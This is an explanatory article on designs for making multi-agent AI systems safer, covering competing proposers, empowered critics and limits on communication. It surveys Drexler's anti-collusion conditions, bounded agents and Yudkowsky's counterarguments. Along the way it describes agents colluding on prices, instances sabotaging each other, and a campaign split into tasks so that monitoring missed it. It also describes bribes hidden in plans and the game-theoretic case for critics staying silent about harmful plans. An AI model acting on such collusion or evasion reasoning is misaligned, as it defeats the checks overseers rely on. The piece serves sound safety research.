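# Safer designs for multi-agent AI systems: competing proposers, critics with power, and limits on information and communication

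## What a multi-agent AI system is and how agents fail together

A multi-agent AI system is a set of AI agents that work on one task or share an environment, so that what one agent does can change what the others do or know. Developers use such systems to write software, look for security flaws and research a question along several lines at once. The links that let agents divide up work also let them pass on mistakes, approve each other's bad work or act together against instructions. Researchers have therefore proposed ways to arrange which agents propose, which criticise and which may talk to each other, in the hope that the group will catch faults instead of multiplying them.

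An agent is a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, running in a loop with tools. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes three steps in the loop: the model plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, and observes the outcome before starting again. Software around the model turns its text into actions, such as running a program, and the results back into text the model can read. Unlike a chatbot that answers once and stops, a coding agent writes a function, runs the tests, reads the error message and tries again, and its mistakes end up in real files.

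The agents in a group can all be instances of one design, each with its own context, the text given to the model. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of these systems, counts a system as multi-agent if its agents interact, regardless of how many models it uses. Two copies of one model that debate each other therefore qualify, but a single agent that drafts, criticises and corrects its own answer in successive steps does not.

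### Orchestrators and swarms

In the simpler arrangement, a lead agent called an orchestrator splits the task, hands the pieces to subagents and collects what they return. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built its Research tool this way, with specialised subagents working in parallel. Commercial coding tools do something similar. Outside coding, Reid and colleagues found little use of this arrangement when they consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups in mid-2026. Where companies did chain agents together, one agent typically passed a customer's query to a specialist agent along with the full context, and often only one agent was active at a time. This leaves few ways for the agents to fail together, but it makes the system less flexible.

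A swarm has dozens to thousands of agents, which divide the work largely among themselves. CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"* compares swarms to bees, which allocate tasks without direction from the queen. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives an example in which 45 agents received the same prompt to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine. The agents shared a forum, reviewed each other's findings, and submitted them to a separate arbiter agent that decided which were new and valid.

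With the Claude Mythos Preview model, the swarm found 266 vulnerabilities while generating 27 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Independent agents, each assigned a section of code, found 21 while generating 6.5 million. The swarm found about three times as many per token, but about half of its finds lay outside the code assigned to the independent agents. Within that code, the two methods performed roughly equally. The swarm's advantage was that its agents were free to move to code where vulnerabilities were easier to find. They also built their own tools and specialised without being told to.

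Agents did worse on work in which they depend on each other. Anthropic had swarms of 10 to 80 agents build a fantasy game over 12 hours. Some runs had prescribed teams, and others had one agent as chief executive. The games were bad in every version, and changing the prompt made little difference. So a hierarchy that exists only in the instructions may not change much. What each agent can read, write and block probably matters more.

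### How agents affect each other

Agents influence each other most obviously through messages, but Yang and colleagues add three other routes. Shared state, such as files, summaries and long-term memory, preserves influence after an exchange ends. For example, one agent can write a wrong summary and shut down, and another can act on it the next day. Delegation passes on authority, so a request from an agent with few permissions may lead an agent with more permissions to use them. Collective decisions, including votes and reviews, combine separate outputs into one result. When a reviewing agent approves a code change, its verdict carries its judgement to everyone who relies on that code.

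The communication graph shows which agents can message which others. If 100 agents can all message each other, each has 99 possible partners, so there are 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 two-way links, where dividing by 2 avoids counting each pair twice. If one agent is instead a hub and the other 99 can message only it, there are 99 links. The gap widens as the group grows, because the number of links in the open arrangement grows roughly with the square of the group's size, while the number with a hub grows roughly in proportion to its size. With 200 agents, the open arrangement has 19,900 links and the hub arrangement has 199.

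The arrangement of the links also matters. A chain of 100 agents has 99 links, just as a hub does, but a message from one end to the other passes through 98 intermediaries, each of which can garble it. With a hub, a message passes through at most one. Because every message reaches the hub, it can inspect everything, but a faulty hub can also mislead everyone. The graph also shows only the links that somebody thought to draw. One file that all 100 agents can read and write lets all 4,950 pairs communicate again, and agents sometimes make their own channels, as OpenAI's did before their attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

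### Three ways in which a group fails

Collusion is cooperation between agents that the designers did not want and that defeats a check. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that for simple systems it may be hard to speak of intent to collude. Anthropic placed between three and eight agents in a pricing game and gave each the goal of maximising its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct channels, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Competition was the check in this market, and it failed even though each agent was pursuing the goal it was given. Sellers have to see prices, so the result does not carry over directly to agents that review each other's code.

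An error can also spread from agent to agent. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each of 100 news articles. GPT-3.5 then repeatedly rewrote each article in different styles and tried to answer the questions from each new version. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and a current model would presumably lose less. But an average loss of about 6% per rewrite is enough to produce this decline, and a reviewer who saw only one step might well let that pass. Harmful instructions can spread too. In a simulation that Hammond and colleagues cite, a single manipulated image spread them through a network of up to a million agents, and the number of steps needed grew only with the logarithm of the network's size.

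The remaining kind of failure, a shared blind spot, can occur without any contact between agents. Agents that run on the same model tend to make the same mistake at the same moment. In an early version of Anthropic's game experiment, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their working copy of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". A clash of names is trivial, but the same tendency matters a great deal when the agents are critics. Suppose each of three critics misses a certain kind of fault one time in ten. All three miss it one time in a thousand if their misses are independent, but one time in ten if they are copies that overlook the same cases. With copies, the second and third critics add confidence without catching any more of these faults.

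These failures can look alike from the outside. When five agents approve a bad plan, they may have colluded, four of them may have copied an early mistake, or their shared model may have a gap in what it learned. Yang and colleagues note that researchers often struggle to tell deliberate coordination from copied errors or shared gaps, and that agreement among agents is weak evidence unless someone has established that they are independent. The remedies also differ. Cutting communication links hinders collusion and slows the spread of errors, but it doesn't fix a blind spot that every agent had from the start. To address a shared blind spot, designers need critics that differ in their model, their training or the information they receive.

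### Why testing each agent alone is not enough

Hammond and colleagues wrote their report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, an organisation that works on the safety of interacting AI systems, and it remains a standard overview of the field. They sort failures by the agents' goals. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, while conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate but should not.

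Seven risk factors underlie these failures. Some agents know things that others do not, which is called information asymmetry. Small changes in who connects to whom can alter the whole group. The report classes these as network effects, along with the spread of errors and the errors that similar models share. Training and market competition can favour bad traits. Agents that adapt to each other can set off feedback loops. Agents may be unable to make credible promises. A group may have abilities or goals that no member has. A group also gives attackers more points of entry.

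Most of these factors are properties of the links between agents or of the whole system, so testing one agent on its own cannot measure them. In an Anthropic experiment, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four agents knew favoured the wrong option, while the facts that were each known to only one agent favoured the right one. A single agent given all the facts chose correctly almost every time, whichever model it ran on. Groups running on Mythos 5, the best performer, chose correctly in about 85% of episodes, and groups running on the other models did so in only 17 to 36%.

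Agents that behave well individually do not reliably behave well together either. Anthropic had three instances of one model convert the same program, each into a different programming language, without telling them about one another. They assumed hostility and began to sabotage each other, though each was only doing its assigned job. The outcome depended heavily on the model. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled.

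The foundation returned to the subject in August 2026, after a year of real incidents, with Anderson's post *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. Of its four lessons, the most relevant to testing is that safety often fails to compose, meaning that a group of agents may lack a safety property that every member has. In a case that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a hacking group used Claude to split an espionage campaign into tasks that looked harmless individually, and other Claude agents carried them out. Anthropic's monitoring did not recognise the campaign from the individual tasks.

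Anderson's next lesson is that misbehaviour can be highly correlated. If one instance goes wrong in some situation, others in the same situation are likely to do the same, so monitors should run on a different model from the agents they watch. He also expects swarms that escape control to tend towards more ambitious goals than their members began with, though he admits the evidence so far is mixed. Last, he warns against treating collusion as the only danger. Training agents to defer to a group may make collusion easier, but training them to resist other agents may make conflict worse. Developers hardly measure any of this. Anderson counted only two sets of multi-agent tests, one of them basic, in the safety documents that accompany new models.

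*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) states that tests of single agents cannot predict collusion or cascading failures. Yang and colleagues are more cautious, which seems right, because some failures that appear in a group are ordinary single-agent failures that interaction did not cause. To show that interaction caused a failure, an experimenter has to remove the link between the agents and see whether the failure goes away. Yang and colleagues add that interaction can lower risk as well as raise it. Single-agent tests are therefore still worth running, since an agent that cheats alone will probably cheat in a group, but passing them is only weak evidence that the group will be safe.

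### Four design choices and four views

Designers who want the group to be safer than its members have four main options. They can separate roles, so that a proposer produces a plan or a code change and a critic looks for faults in it. They can give the critic power, such as a veto that the proposer cannot override. They can control what each agent may know, remember or pass on, which can keep a critic from simply absorbing the proposer's reasoning. And they can limit communication by allowing only a few direct links between agents and using ordinary software to enforce this.

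There are roughly four views on whether such designs work. The first, whose best-known statement is Eric Drexler's 2022 proposal, is that designers can prevent collusion by giving agents separate, competing roles and restricting what they share. Sceptics reply that sufficiently capable agents will cooperate anyway, because they are similar and stand to gain from it. A third group would rather not depend on the agents' motives, and wants software outside the agents to check each message and action against fixed rules before it takes effect. A fourth group would let agents talk freely in open, audited channels and help enforce the rules on each other, using methods from human institutions such as the sanctions, whistleblowing and audits that *Institutional AI* (2026) lists among remedies for collusion.

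## The case for separate, competing roles

Eric Drexler, an engineer who wrote influential early books on nanotechnology, developed the case for separate roles to argue against the claim that superintelligent AI systems would inevitably collude and act as one. Many safety researchers pictured the danger as a single superintelligent system, far more capable than any human expert. *Applying superintelligence without collusion* (2022) opens by describing inevitable collusion as the usual objection to having several such systems check each other. If the objection were right, adding critics would be pointless, because they would collude with the systems they were meant to check.

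Drexler presents this idea in four pages of *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), his book-length report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In a later essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he recalls that Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, urged him to publish it around 1990. The four pages concern "oracles", systems that only answer questions. Drexler assumes that developers can build oracles that answer at a superhuman level, and that they can control what information reaches each one during development and use. He allows that any oracle might give deceptive answers in pursuit of an unwanted goal, and asks how to arrange them so that the group's answers are still trustworthy. An answer can be a plan, so the argument also applies to large practical projects.

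### Four roles in building a factory

In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), Drexler contrasts a single agent, which makes and carries out its own plans, with an "open agency", an organisation of AI systems and people in which different parts plan, evaluate and act. He accepts that a single agent may be fine for driving a car, where one driver makes quick decisions, but building a factory requires coordinating many skills and technologies over time. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* divides such work into four roles: proposing, choosing, executing and overseeing. Drexler describes each role in only about a sentence, so who sees what in the following example is an extrapolation from his conditions against collusion.

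Suppose a company wants to build a battery factory. It prompts several generative models with the goal, the budget and the site's constraints, and they compete to propose plans and criticise them. One model proposes a single large building, and another proposes three smaller ones built in stages. Each proposer receives the prompt and the engineering data, but not its rivals' drafts or the identity of its critics. Proposers cannot spend money, sign contracts or select their own plans. The company discards most of the plans.

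People then choose a plan, with advice from AI systems that compete to find problems and discuss the options. One adviser might notice that the cheapest plan depends on a permit that the local authority rarely grants. The advisers see all the plans but cannot carry out any of them. Drexler's 2023 version describes independent mechanisms for comparison and evaluation, and is less clear about how much is left to people. One reader thought people would have to respond at every decision and worried about the delay, while another thought AI models could do the evaluation alone.

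Once the company has chosen a plan, it splits the plan into small tasks, such as surveying the ground, ordering steel and programming the robots. Specialised agents compete to do each task on time and within budget. The agent that orders steel sees the specification and its own spending limit. It does not need to see how the company is financing the project, and it cannot change the plan or its limit. The system that wrote the plan does not carry it out, so a proposer that hid a harmful step would need the reviewers to miss it and an unrelated agent to perform it.

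Other AI systems oversee the work by comparing invoices and site readings with the budget, milestones and regulations. They report to people, who can revise the plan. They do none of the construction, so they never evaluate their own work. In the 2019 report, Drexler also allowed for AI monitors with much more power, which could intervene to prevent a problem instead of only reporting it.

A reader of *The Open Agency Model* objected that even agents that mostly do what people want would be under heavy pressure to obtain larger budgets. Another reader replied that deception leaves a record, and that people will stop using a model once they catch it lying. The first reader answered that he was concerned with the behaviour of the whole system, not lies by individual agents. He seems right, because agents that compete on price and speed will tend to cut whatever the overseers do not measure,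 even if none of them lies or conspires. Separate roles therefore help more against deception than against badly chosen targets.

### Strong models in every role

Very large and capable models could fill every role in an agency. Drexler's roles describe relationships, and in his words "division of labor does not imply division of competence". He rejects the idea that an agency is safe because each part is too weak to cause trouble. The critics probably need to be strong, since a weak critic would miss a cleverly hidden fault in a strong proposer's plan.

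The cheapest way to get strong models in every role is to take the best one available and prompt it differently for each. In one of the forum comments collected in *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, Drexler welcomes a similar arrangement, in which a language model simulates diverse, short-lived agents on demand. But the same model then supplies both the plan and the criticism, so any blind spot it has will affect both. Elsewhere in the collection, Drexler accepts that copies will always "collude" in a trivial sense, because they give identical and potentially deceptive answers to identical inputs. He adds that whether using copies is a problem depends on the context.

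Separating the roles also makes plans easier to inspect, because the system that makes a plan has to communicate it to others. A single agent can keep its plan in its internal workings, where nobody can read it. In an agency, other systems have to understand the plan well enough to act on it, and the people choosing a plan can reject one that is badly explained. However, Drexler concedes that a message written in human language may still mean something that humans cannot interpret. He thinks capable AI systems could probably explain such messages, but that it would be unwise to rely on this.

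The reader who objected about budgets also asked what all this adds beyond giving an organisation AI tools. The roles alone add little. Drexler says in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that the architecture follows patterns in human organisations and is so intuitive that it should not need a name. The more useful part of his work is a list of conditions that would make it hard for the members of such an organisation to conspire.

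### Six conditions that help or disrupt collusion

Drexler describes the list as inspired by elementary game theory. The list pairs each condition that helps collusion with one that disrupts it, and names a design choice that would create the disruptive condition. The 2019 report had five pairs, and Drexler added communication later.

| | Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion | Matching design choice |
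|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Few, so few have to join | Many, so many have to join | Several different systems propose alternatives |
| Sensitivity to a defector | Partial collusion is enough | Collusion fails unless it is complete | Diverse critics, any one of which might disrupt a deception |
| Diversity | Similar actors, with shared histories and objectives | Different histories and opposed objectives | Competing proposers and critics |
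| Communication | Information can flow between any pair | Information flows through limited channels | A sparse, carefully designed communication graph |
| Repetition | Repeated decisions with observable actions | Single decisions with limited observation | Fixed models that treat each problem without memory of the last |
| Shared knowledge | All actors know the circumstances above, and know that the others know | Actors lack shared knowledge of facts that matter strategically | Each system gets information relevant to its own task |

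The number of actors matters most when a single defector can stop a deception. Suppose ten agents review the factory plan, and each has a 90% chance of going along with a deception, independently of the others. (These numbers are illustrative, since Drexler gives none.) If the deception needs all ten, it succeeds with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With fifty reviewers, the probability falls to about 0.5%. But if the company approves the plan by majority vote, the deception needs only six of the ten, and it succeeds more than 99% of the time. Adding reviewers would then make the deception more likely to succeed. Drexler therefore wants any single critic to be able to disrupt a deception, though a system that obeys every objection also lets one faulty critic hold up a good plan.

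A large group can also make an agent less willing to collude. Let *G* be what an agent gains if the deception succeeds, *L* what it loses if someone exposes it, and *q* the probability that everyone else stays silent. If honesty brings neither gain nor loss, an agent can expect to gain from colluding only when *qG* > (1 − *q*)*L*, or equivalently when *q* > *L*/(*G* + *L*). If the loss from exposure is nine times the gain from success, *q* must exceed 90%. A single partner must then be more than 90% likely to stay silent, while ten partners acting independently must each be about 99% likely to.

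It is harder to say what an AI system would lose through exposure. The reader who defended Drexler compared exposure to execution, because people would stop using the model. That would deter a model only if its objectives depend on its future use. A model with no such objective has an *L* close to zero, so the calculation offers little protection.

Diversity makes deception harder in two ways. Opposed objectives give an agent a reason to defect, as when developers train a critic by rewarding it for each real fault it finds. Different histories make it less likely that all the reviewers go along with a deception for the same reason. The 35% in the example assumed that the ten agents chose independently. If they are copies that always respond to the plan in the same way, either all ten go along or none does, and the deception succeeds 90% of the time. Calling one copy a proposer and another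 a critic may change their behaviour somewhat, but it would take experiments to measure how much, and Drexler offers none.

Limits on communication make it hard for agents to collude, even if they try to. For example, a proposer might be allowed to send only a plan in a fixed format, and a critic to return only a list of faults. Neither could openly offer the other a deal. They might still hide signals in the plan or the list, so the limits don't rule out collusion.

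Repetition matters because agents that will meet again can reward loyalty and punish betrayal. In game theory, this can sustain cooperation even between purely selfish players. Anthropic's pricing game had both repetition and observable actions, and its agents kept matching each other's prices after they lost their direct channels. Drexler would remove the prospect of future rewards and punishments by applying a fixed model to one problem after another, without letting it remember the previous ones. This suits a system that answers a question and stops better than an agent that works for hours, sees the results of its actions and leaves files for other agents to read. A developer could wipe the agent's memory after each job, but it would still make many decisions within the job.

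The remaining condition concerns what agents know about each other. A critic may be willing to collude but unable to tell whether the proposer is willing too, how many other critics will read the plan, or whether the plan is a test. Each doubt lowers its estimate of *q*. Developers cannot easily hide the general idea of such designs from a model trained on much of the internet, but they have a better chance of hiding the details of a particular system, such as which model wrote a plan.

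### Incentives and engineering

If every agent already wanted to collude, letting any single critic expose the scheme would achieve nothing, because no critic would choose to do so. Having more agents would help only by making coordination more cumbersome, and the attempt to give agents opposed objectives would already have failed. The conditions on numbers, defectors and opposed objectives are therefore mainly claims about incentives rather than engineering, and they require at least one agent with something to gain from defecting.

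Limits on communication would still hinder agents that are willing to collude. This is an engineering claim, and it fails if the agents find a channel that the developers overlooked. The conditions on repetition and shared knowledge also depend partly on engineering, because developers can wipe memory and withhold information, and can check that they have done so. But these conditions also depend on a prediction about how agents reason, namely that an agent in that position will choose honesty.

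Drexler also argues that developers have good engineering reasons to choose these designs anyway, because several proposers give better answers, critics catch poor ones, and fixed models give stable results. Practice in 2026 supports him only in part. Anthropic's swarm for finding vulnerabilities had a separate arbiter, but its agents were similar and communicated freely, and his table lists both as conditions that help collusion. Developers also give agents long-term memory because it is useful. Developers can make Drexler's choices if they want to, but building a good product will not always lead to them, and running many agents adds costs.

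In 2023, Drexler expected the designs to grow out of language models that generate many outputs, most of which people discard. He regarded agents based on language models as opaque and unitary, and doubted that they were the best starting point for safe AI. Developers have since built many such agents. His argument can still apply to an agency made of them, but developers have to build in the separation and short memory that he could take for granted in a system that only answers questions.

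### How much the argument proves

In the 2022 discussion, Drexler said that he had given a "there-exists" argument against a "for-all" proposition. His opponents claimed that all groups of superintelligent systems would collude, so he needs only to show that some would not, and an example of a group that would collude doesn't refute him. He wrote that dismissing the whole approach would take something like a theorem. The 2019 report also quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who had written that the case for robust collusion rested on many implicit assumptions and that he had not yet seen an explicit version.

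Adam Jermyn, another researcher in the discussion, thought this standard unhelpful because people deciding which designs to work on need to know how likely each one is to succeed. He considered collusion between copies reasonably likely and knew of no way to prevent it. For designers, Jermyn's argument is stronger. Drexler's argument is a good reason not to dismiss every multi-agent design, but a company building a particular system needs to know whether that system resists collusion. The company can use the six conditions to decide what to check, but they don't specify how many critics are enough or how different the critics have to be.

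In a footnote, the 2019 report considers the hardest case, in which systems are so capable that, even when almost isolated, they infer that others like themselves exist and reason their way to cooperating without exchanging a message. Drexler replies that such systems would also infer that different systems exist, including adversarial judges and competitors, and would correctly conclude that collusion is risky or infeasible. This answer works only if those judges really are different and would expose collusion. It also does not satisfy Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects systems much smarter than people to find a way to cooperate whenever they all gain from it.

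Even a successful agency would not stop someone else from building a dangerous agent. Drexler accepts this and says that lasting safety also needs stable defences against incompetent, irresponsible or malicious people. He thinks people can use advanced AI safely without breakthroughs in alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, but that further progress in alignment would make AI more useful, including for safety. The structure is meant to tolerate imperfect alignment, but it still depends on some of the critics working as intended.

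### Limiting what each agent can do

Drexler would leave every model as capable as its developers can make it. Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, want to limit the agents as well as separate them. In their proposed "bounded multi-agent systems", developers restrict each agent's abilities, permissions and resources, then combine the agents to do work that none could do alone.

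They define an agent as bounded with respect to a set of goals if some constraint on its information, architecture, resources or possible actions stops it from achieving all of them perfectly, or from pursuing them without cost. The same agent can be bounded for one set of goals and practically unbounded for another. A calculator does the arithmetic it supports about as well as anything could, but it cannot prove a theorem. Two chess programs can also have different bounds. One that looks up positions in a table improves with more memory but not with more computing time, while one that searches ahead improves with more computation but not with more stored games. A developer therefore has to know what kind of agent it has before choosing which resource to restrict.

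Some bounds on an agent are hard, such as a fixed budget for computation, a permission system or a ban on external communication. Others are soft, such as a penalty in training for having a large impact on the environment. A hard bound holds whatever the agent's goals are, provided the software that imposes it works, but an agent may exceed a soft bound if it values its goal enough to accept the penalty.

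Drexler's approach could use one of the most capable models available to order steel for the battery factory, as long as that model's role was separate. Hyland and colleagues would prefer an agent that is mainly good at purchasing. It would accept requests in a fixed format, have access only to the data it needed and leave a record that an auditor could check. They warn in particular against giving one agent private data, untrusted web content and unrestricted external communication together, which security researchers call the "lethal trifecta". Such an agent can read a malicious instruction and follow it by sending private data to an outsider.

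The agent that coordinates the others needs limits too. If an orchestrator has every tool and sees all the information, it can control the rest, and the system is in effect a single powerful agent again. Hyland and colleagues suggest restricting orchestrators to routing tasks, having several independent orchestrators check each other, and making the rules for allocating work transparent. They would leave safety-critical decisions to people or certified systems. Drexler's four roles include no orchestrator, but someone in the factory example has to split the plan into tasks and assign them. If one agent does all of this, the same problem arises.

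The two proposals also disagree about how broad a system's knowledge should be. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler argues that a system can know a great deal about the world and still perform a narrow, safe task. For example, a good machine translator needs to understand sport, chemistry and human motives, but it only turns one text into another. He would let systems know whatever their task requires, except for particular facts that could help them conspire. Hyland and colleagues want to restrict broad competence itself where they can, because they think narrow agents are easier to understand and less likely to scheme. They accept that this means less general capability for the same amount of computation.

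Hyland and colleagues also accept that this approach will not always work. Open-ended research and complex planning may be hard to divide, and narrow agents can fail when conditions change. Useful and dangerous abilities often overlap, since a system that plans well can also use that skill to plan harm. Where developers cannot remove a dangerous ability, they would separate the other things that harm requires by keeping knowledge apart from authority, planning from execution, access from communication, and proposal from approval. A capable planner that cannot act is much like Drexler's proposer.

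The larger difference is what happens when the agents do cooperate against their designers. Drexler argues that they will find this too difficult or too risky. If he is wrong about a particular system, its operators face several highly capable models working together. With bounded agents, each colluder brings only limited skills and permissions, which gives some protection, but less than it first appears. Hyland and colleagues argue, by analogy with cells, firms and scientific communities, that a group can do things none of its members can do alone, and this applies to harmful tasks as much as useful ones. A planner without purchasing rights and a purchaser that cannot plan could together do what the bounds stopped each from doing alone. Hyland and colleagues therefore want limits on the whole system too, with agents communicating only through channels that people can read and monitor for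 collusion.

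## The case that capable agents will cooperate anyway

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks arrangements like Drexler's stop working once the systems are much smarter than people. He argued this in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, and again later that year in the discussion under Drexler's essay on collusion.

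Yudkowsky imagines 20 systems far more intelligent than the people running them, each of which would do better if all 20 cooperated than if they all betrayed each other. Their operators have arranged the incentives so that betrayal looks like the best move. He thinks it arrogant to expect this to work, because the operators have only ruled out the strategies they thought of. The winning strategy might be fairly ordinary. Each system could simulate a range of systems it might be dealing with, and cooperate if it expects enough cooperation in return.

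Yudkowsky expects the deal to leave people out because they could not predict whether the AI systems would keep their promises. A conditional promise is useful only if the other side can work out whether you will keep it. He thinks superintelligent systems could work this out by reasoning about each other's code. If people could predict AI systems that well, he adds, they would not need many of them to check each other. They could negotiate with a single system, or build one they knew would cooperate.

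Drexler replied that this had no bearing on his proposal, and asked again for explicit assumptions. Yudkowsky conceded that some possible set of 20 superintelligences contains a defector, but thought this mattered little, since almost any kind of set is possible. He cared about the systems that developers can produce by training huge neural networks they don't understand.

Drexler then objected that talk of "superintelligences" treats intelligence as a kind of creature, when it is a property that a system can have at some task. A language model trained only to predict text contains a great deal of knowledge and can imitate agents without pursuing goals of its own, so it would not look for a better deal. This argument applies less well to today's agents, because developers train them to finish long tasks.

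Paul Christiano gave the most direct reply on prediction in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), which argues that early AI systems will be too messy to reason about each other's code and will have to judge each other by behaviour, with much the same tools that people use. This seems right for language models, which consist of billions of numbers that nobody can simply read. But agents may not need to read code to cooperate, since watching the public listings was enough in Anthropic's pricing game.

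### A bribe inside the plan

*AGI Ruin* gives an example with one proposer and one critic. The proposer designs microscopic machines and secretly wants to turn the universe into staples. The critic secretly wants paperclips. The proposer doesn't know what the critic wants, but it can commit to giving half the universe to any critic that approves the design. If the critic can verify the commitment, it gains by approving. Alternatively, the proposer could hide code in its design for a new superintelligence that will divide the universe between them, in a form that a superhuman critic would recognise.

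Limits on communication cannot block an offer contained in the plan itself. The risk depends on the plan, since an order for steel has little room for a hidden program but a million lines of factory control software have plenty. Every critic that could block the plan would also have to accept the offer, including any that developers trained to find hidden code.

Christiano's main objection is that the example concerns what AI systems want, whereas developers can select systems for what they do. Developers can keep training and searching until they find a critic that raises compelling objections to other systems' proposals, whatever its incentives. He accuses Yudkowsky of switching between two claims, that AI systems will cooperate and that the activities developers can verify and train for won't work as checks. Yudkowsky's argument fails if either claim is false.

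Christiano also limits this reply by conceding that a sufficiently capable system could perform well in training under a very wide range of motives, because good performance preserves its influence. A critic this capable could expose every fault in training and then let one through in a real plan. Developers could reduce this risk by planting faults in real work for as long as the critic is in use, but only if the critic cannot recognise the planted ones.

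### Whether opposed goals would prevent a coalition

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* describes a hope that many people share. AI systems whose goals differ from ours probably have goals that differ from each other's too, so developers could play them off against one another. A commenter in the Drexler discussion defended a version of this hope, arguing that power helps with almost any goal and that a galaxy rebuilt for one purpose is not available for another. The commenter concluded that the systems are natural rivals and that any alliance will last only until one of them can overpower the rest.

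Yudkowsky answered that allies don't need similar goals. They can gain from cooperating unless their goals are exact opposites or related in some equally exotic way. Another commenter, whose replies Yudkowsky endorsed, worked this out for two systems that people might switch off. Suppose owning the universe is worth 1 to each system, and nobody owning it, which is the result if both are switched off, is worth 0. If the rival owning it is worth −1, the two are true opponents, and tossing a coin for the universe is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, no better than both being switched off. But if one system's only goal is to make paperclips and the other's is to make staples, the rival's victory is worth 0 to each, so the coin toss is worth 0.5. Both systems then do better by getting rid of the people first and tossing the coin afterwards.

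The defender of natural rivalry replied that people are a third player, and that one AI system is as likely to join people against the other system as the two systems are to join forces. The question then becomes who can make a credible deal with whom, and Yudkowsky already thought AI systems had the advantage there. The commenter hoped the same advantage could help people. If developers partly aligned several systems, those systems could identify each other and form a coalition, and their errors would be unlikely to overlap. But the commenter put little weight on the outcome Drexler wants, in which people stay in charge and use the systems as services.

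Someone else suggested giving some of the systems the goal of attacking the others' work. Yudkowsky accepted that exactly opposite goals might lead at least one system to defect, but said that creating them would take far more control over goals than current training provides. It would probably be enough for a critic to value finding faults in factory plans more than anything a proposer can offer it, even if their goals aren't exactly opposite. Developers would still have to instil that preference reliably.

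Even real rivalry might not protect people. The Foresight Institute's book *Gaming the Future* expresses the hope that a variety of AI systems could reproduce the checks and balances of the US constitution. Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), a response to the book, describes the worry that the systems could keep each other in check and still treat people as an unchecked government would. European empires, for example, fought each other for centuries and still divided most of Africa among themselves.

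### A game of silence

A small game makes the disagreement more precise. Twenty agents review a harmful plan, and each either stays silent or reports it. If all 20 stay silent, the plan goes through and each agent gets 10 points. If any agent reports it, the plan is blocked and each silent agent loses 5 points. An agent that reports gets 1 point whatever the others do. The numbers are illustrative.

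Let *Q* be the probability that the other 19 all stay silent. The expected value of silence is 10*Q* − 5(1 − *Q*), or 15*Q* − 5. This is more than the 1 from reporting whenever *Q* is above 0.4. If each of the others independently stays silent with probability *p*, then *Q* = *p*¹⁹.

| How the other 19 behave | Chance that all stay silent | Value of silence | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, each silent with probability 0.95 | 38% | 0.66 | Report |
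| Independent, each silent with probability 0.99 | 83% | 7.4 | Stay silent |
| Copies that all choose alike, silent with probability 0.95 | 95% | 9.25 | Stay silent |
| Copies that all choose alike, silent with probability 0.5 | 50% | 2.5 | Stay silent |

For independent agents, staying silent becomes the better choice when each partner's reliability, *p*, exceeds about 0.953. An agent that thinks each partner is 95% reliable should therefore report, while one that can establish 99% reliability should stay silent. Yudkowsky's systems, which simulate each other and cooperate above a threshold, are doing this calculation with good estimates of *p*. Drexler's conditions on diversity, communication and shared knowledge are meant to keep those estimates poor.

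The same 95% leads to the opposite choice if the other agents' decisions are not independent. If the other 19 always choose alike, *Q* equals *p*, and the tipping point falls from about 95% to 40%. If the agent making the choice is also a copy and knows that all 20 will choose as it does, it only has to compare a payoff of 10 with a payoff of 1.

Developers could try to change the payoffs by rewarding agents that report collusion. When independent partners are each 99% reliable, the reward has to exceed 7.4. With 20 copies that know they choose alike, it has to exceed 10, the full payoff from collusion. That is feasible if the agents would gain only an easy approval by colluding, but no reward could exceed the value of controlling the world. Adding independent agents also helps. At 99% reliability, reporting becomes the better choice once there are 93 of them.

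The game also has two stable outcomes, because each agent does best by matching what it expects from the others, whether that is silence or a report. Every agent prefers the outcome in which all stay silent, so Yudkowsky expects capable agents to reach it. But the payoffs alone are not enough, because the agents also need some way to form the same expectation. How easily they can do so depends on how well they can predict each other.

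### Copies of one model

Today's systems are more like copies of a single system than independent agents. *ChatGPT-4 is more unified than one would have expected* points out that all copies of ChatGPT are identical and do not persist separately. It concludes that Yudkowsky was right that AI would turn out to be a single agent, and that Drexler and the economist Robin Hanson were wrong.

Identical models do not always act together, though. In Anthropic's program-conversion experiment, three instances with different tasks sabotaged each other. The bottom rows of the table apply most clearly to copies that receive the same input, such as 20 reviewers with the same prompt and plan.

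Drexler agrees that designers must sometimes treat several copies as a single source of information, but he lists constraints that can work even among copies. Limits on communication prevent any coordination that depends on new shared knowledge. Without a shared clock, copies cannot act at the same moment or in a planned sequence. Auditors can also save a copy's state, rerun it many times under varied conditions, and look for changes in its behaviour. Drexler thinks such probing would make some kinds of deception unwise, since a copy that deceives in one run may get caught in another. He suggests it for offline copies. It would be much harder with an agent that has already sent emails or spent money, because the auditors cannot reset the outside world.

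### Critics that think about deception

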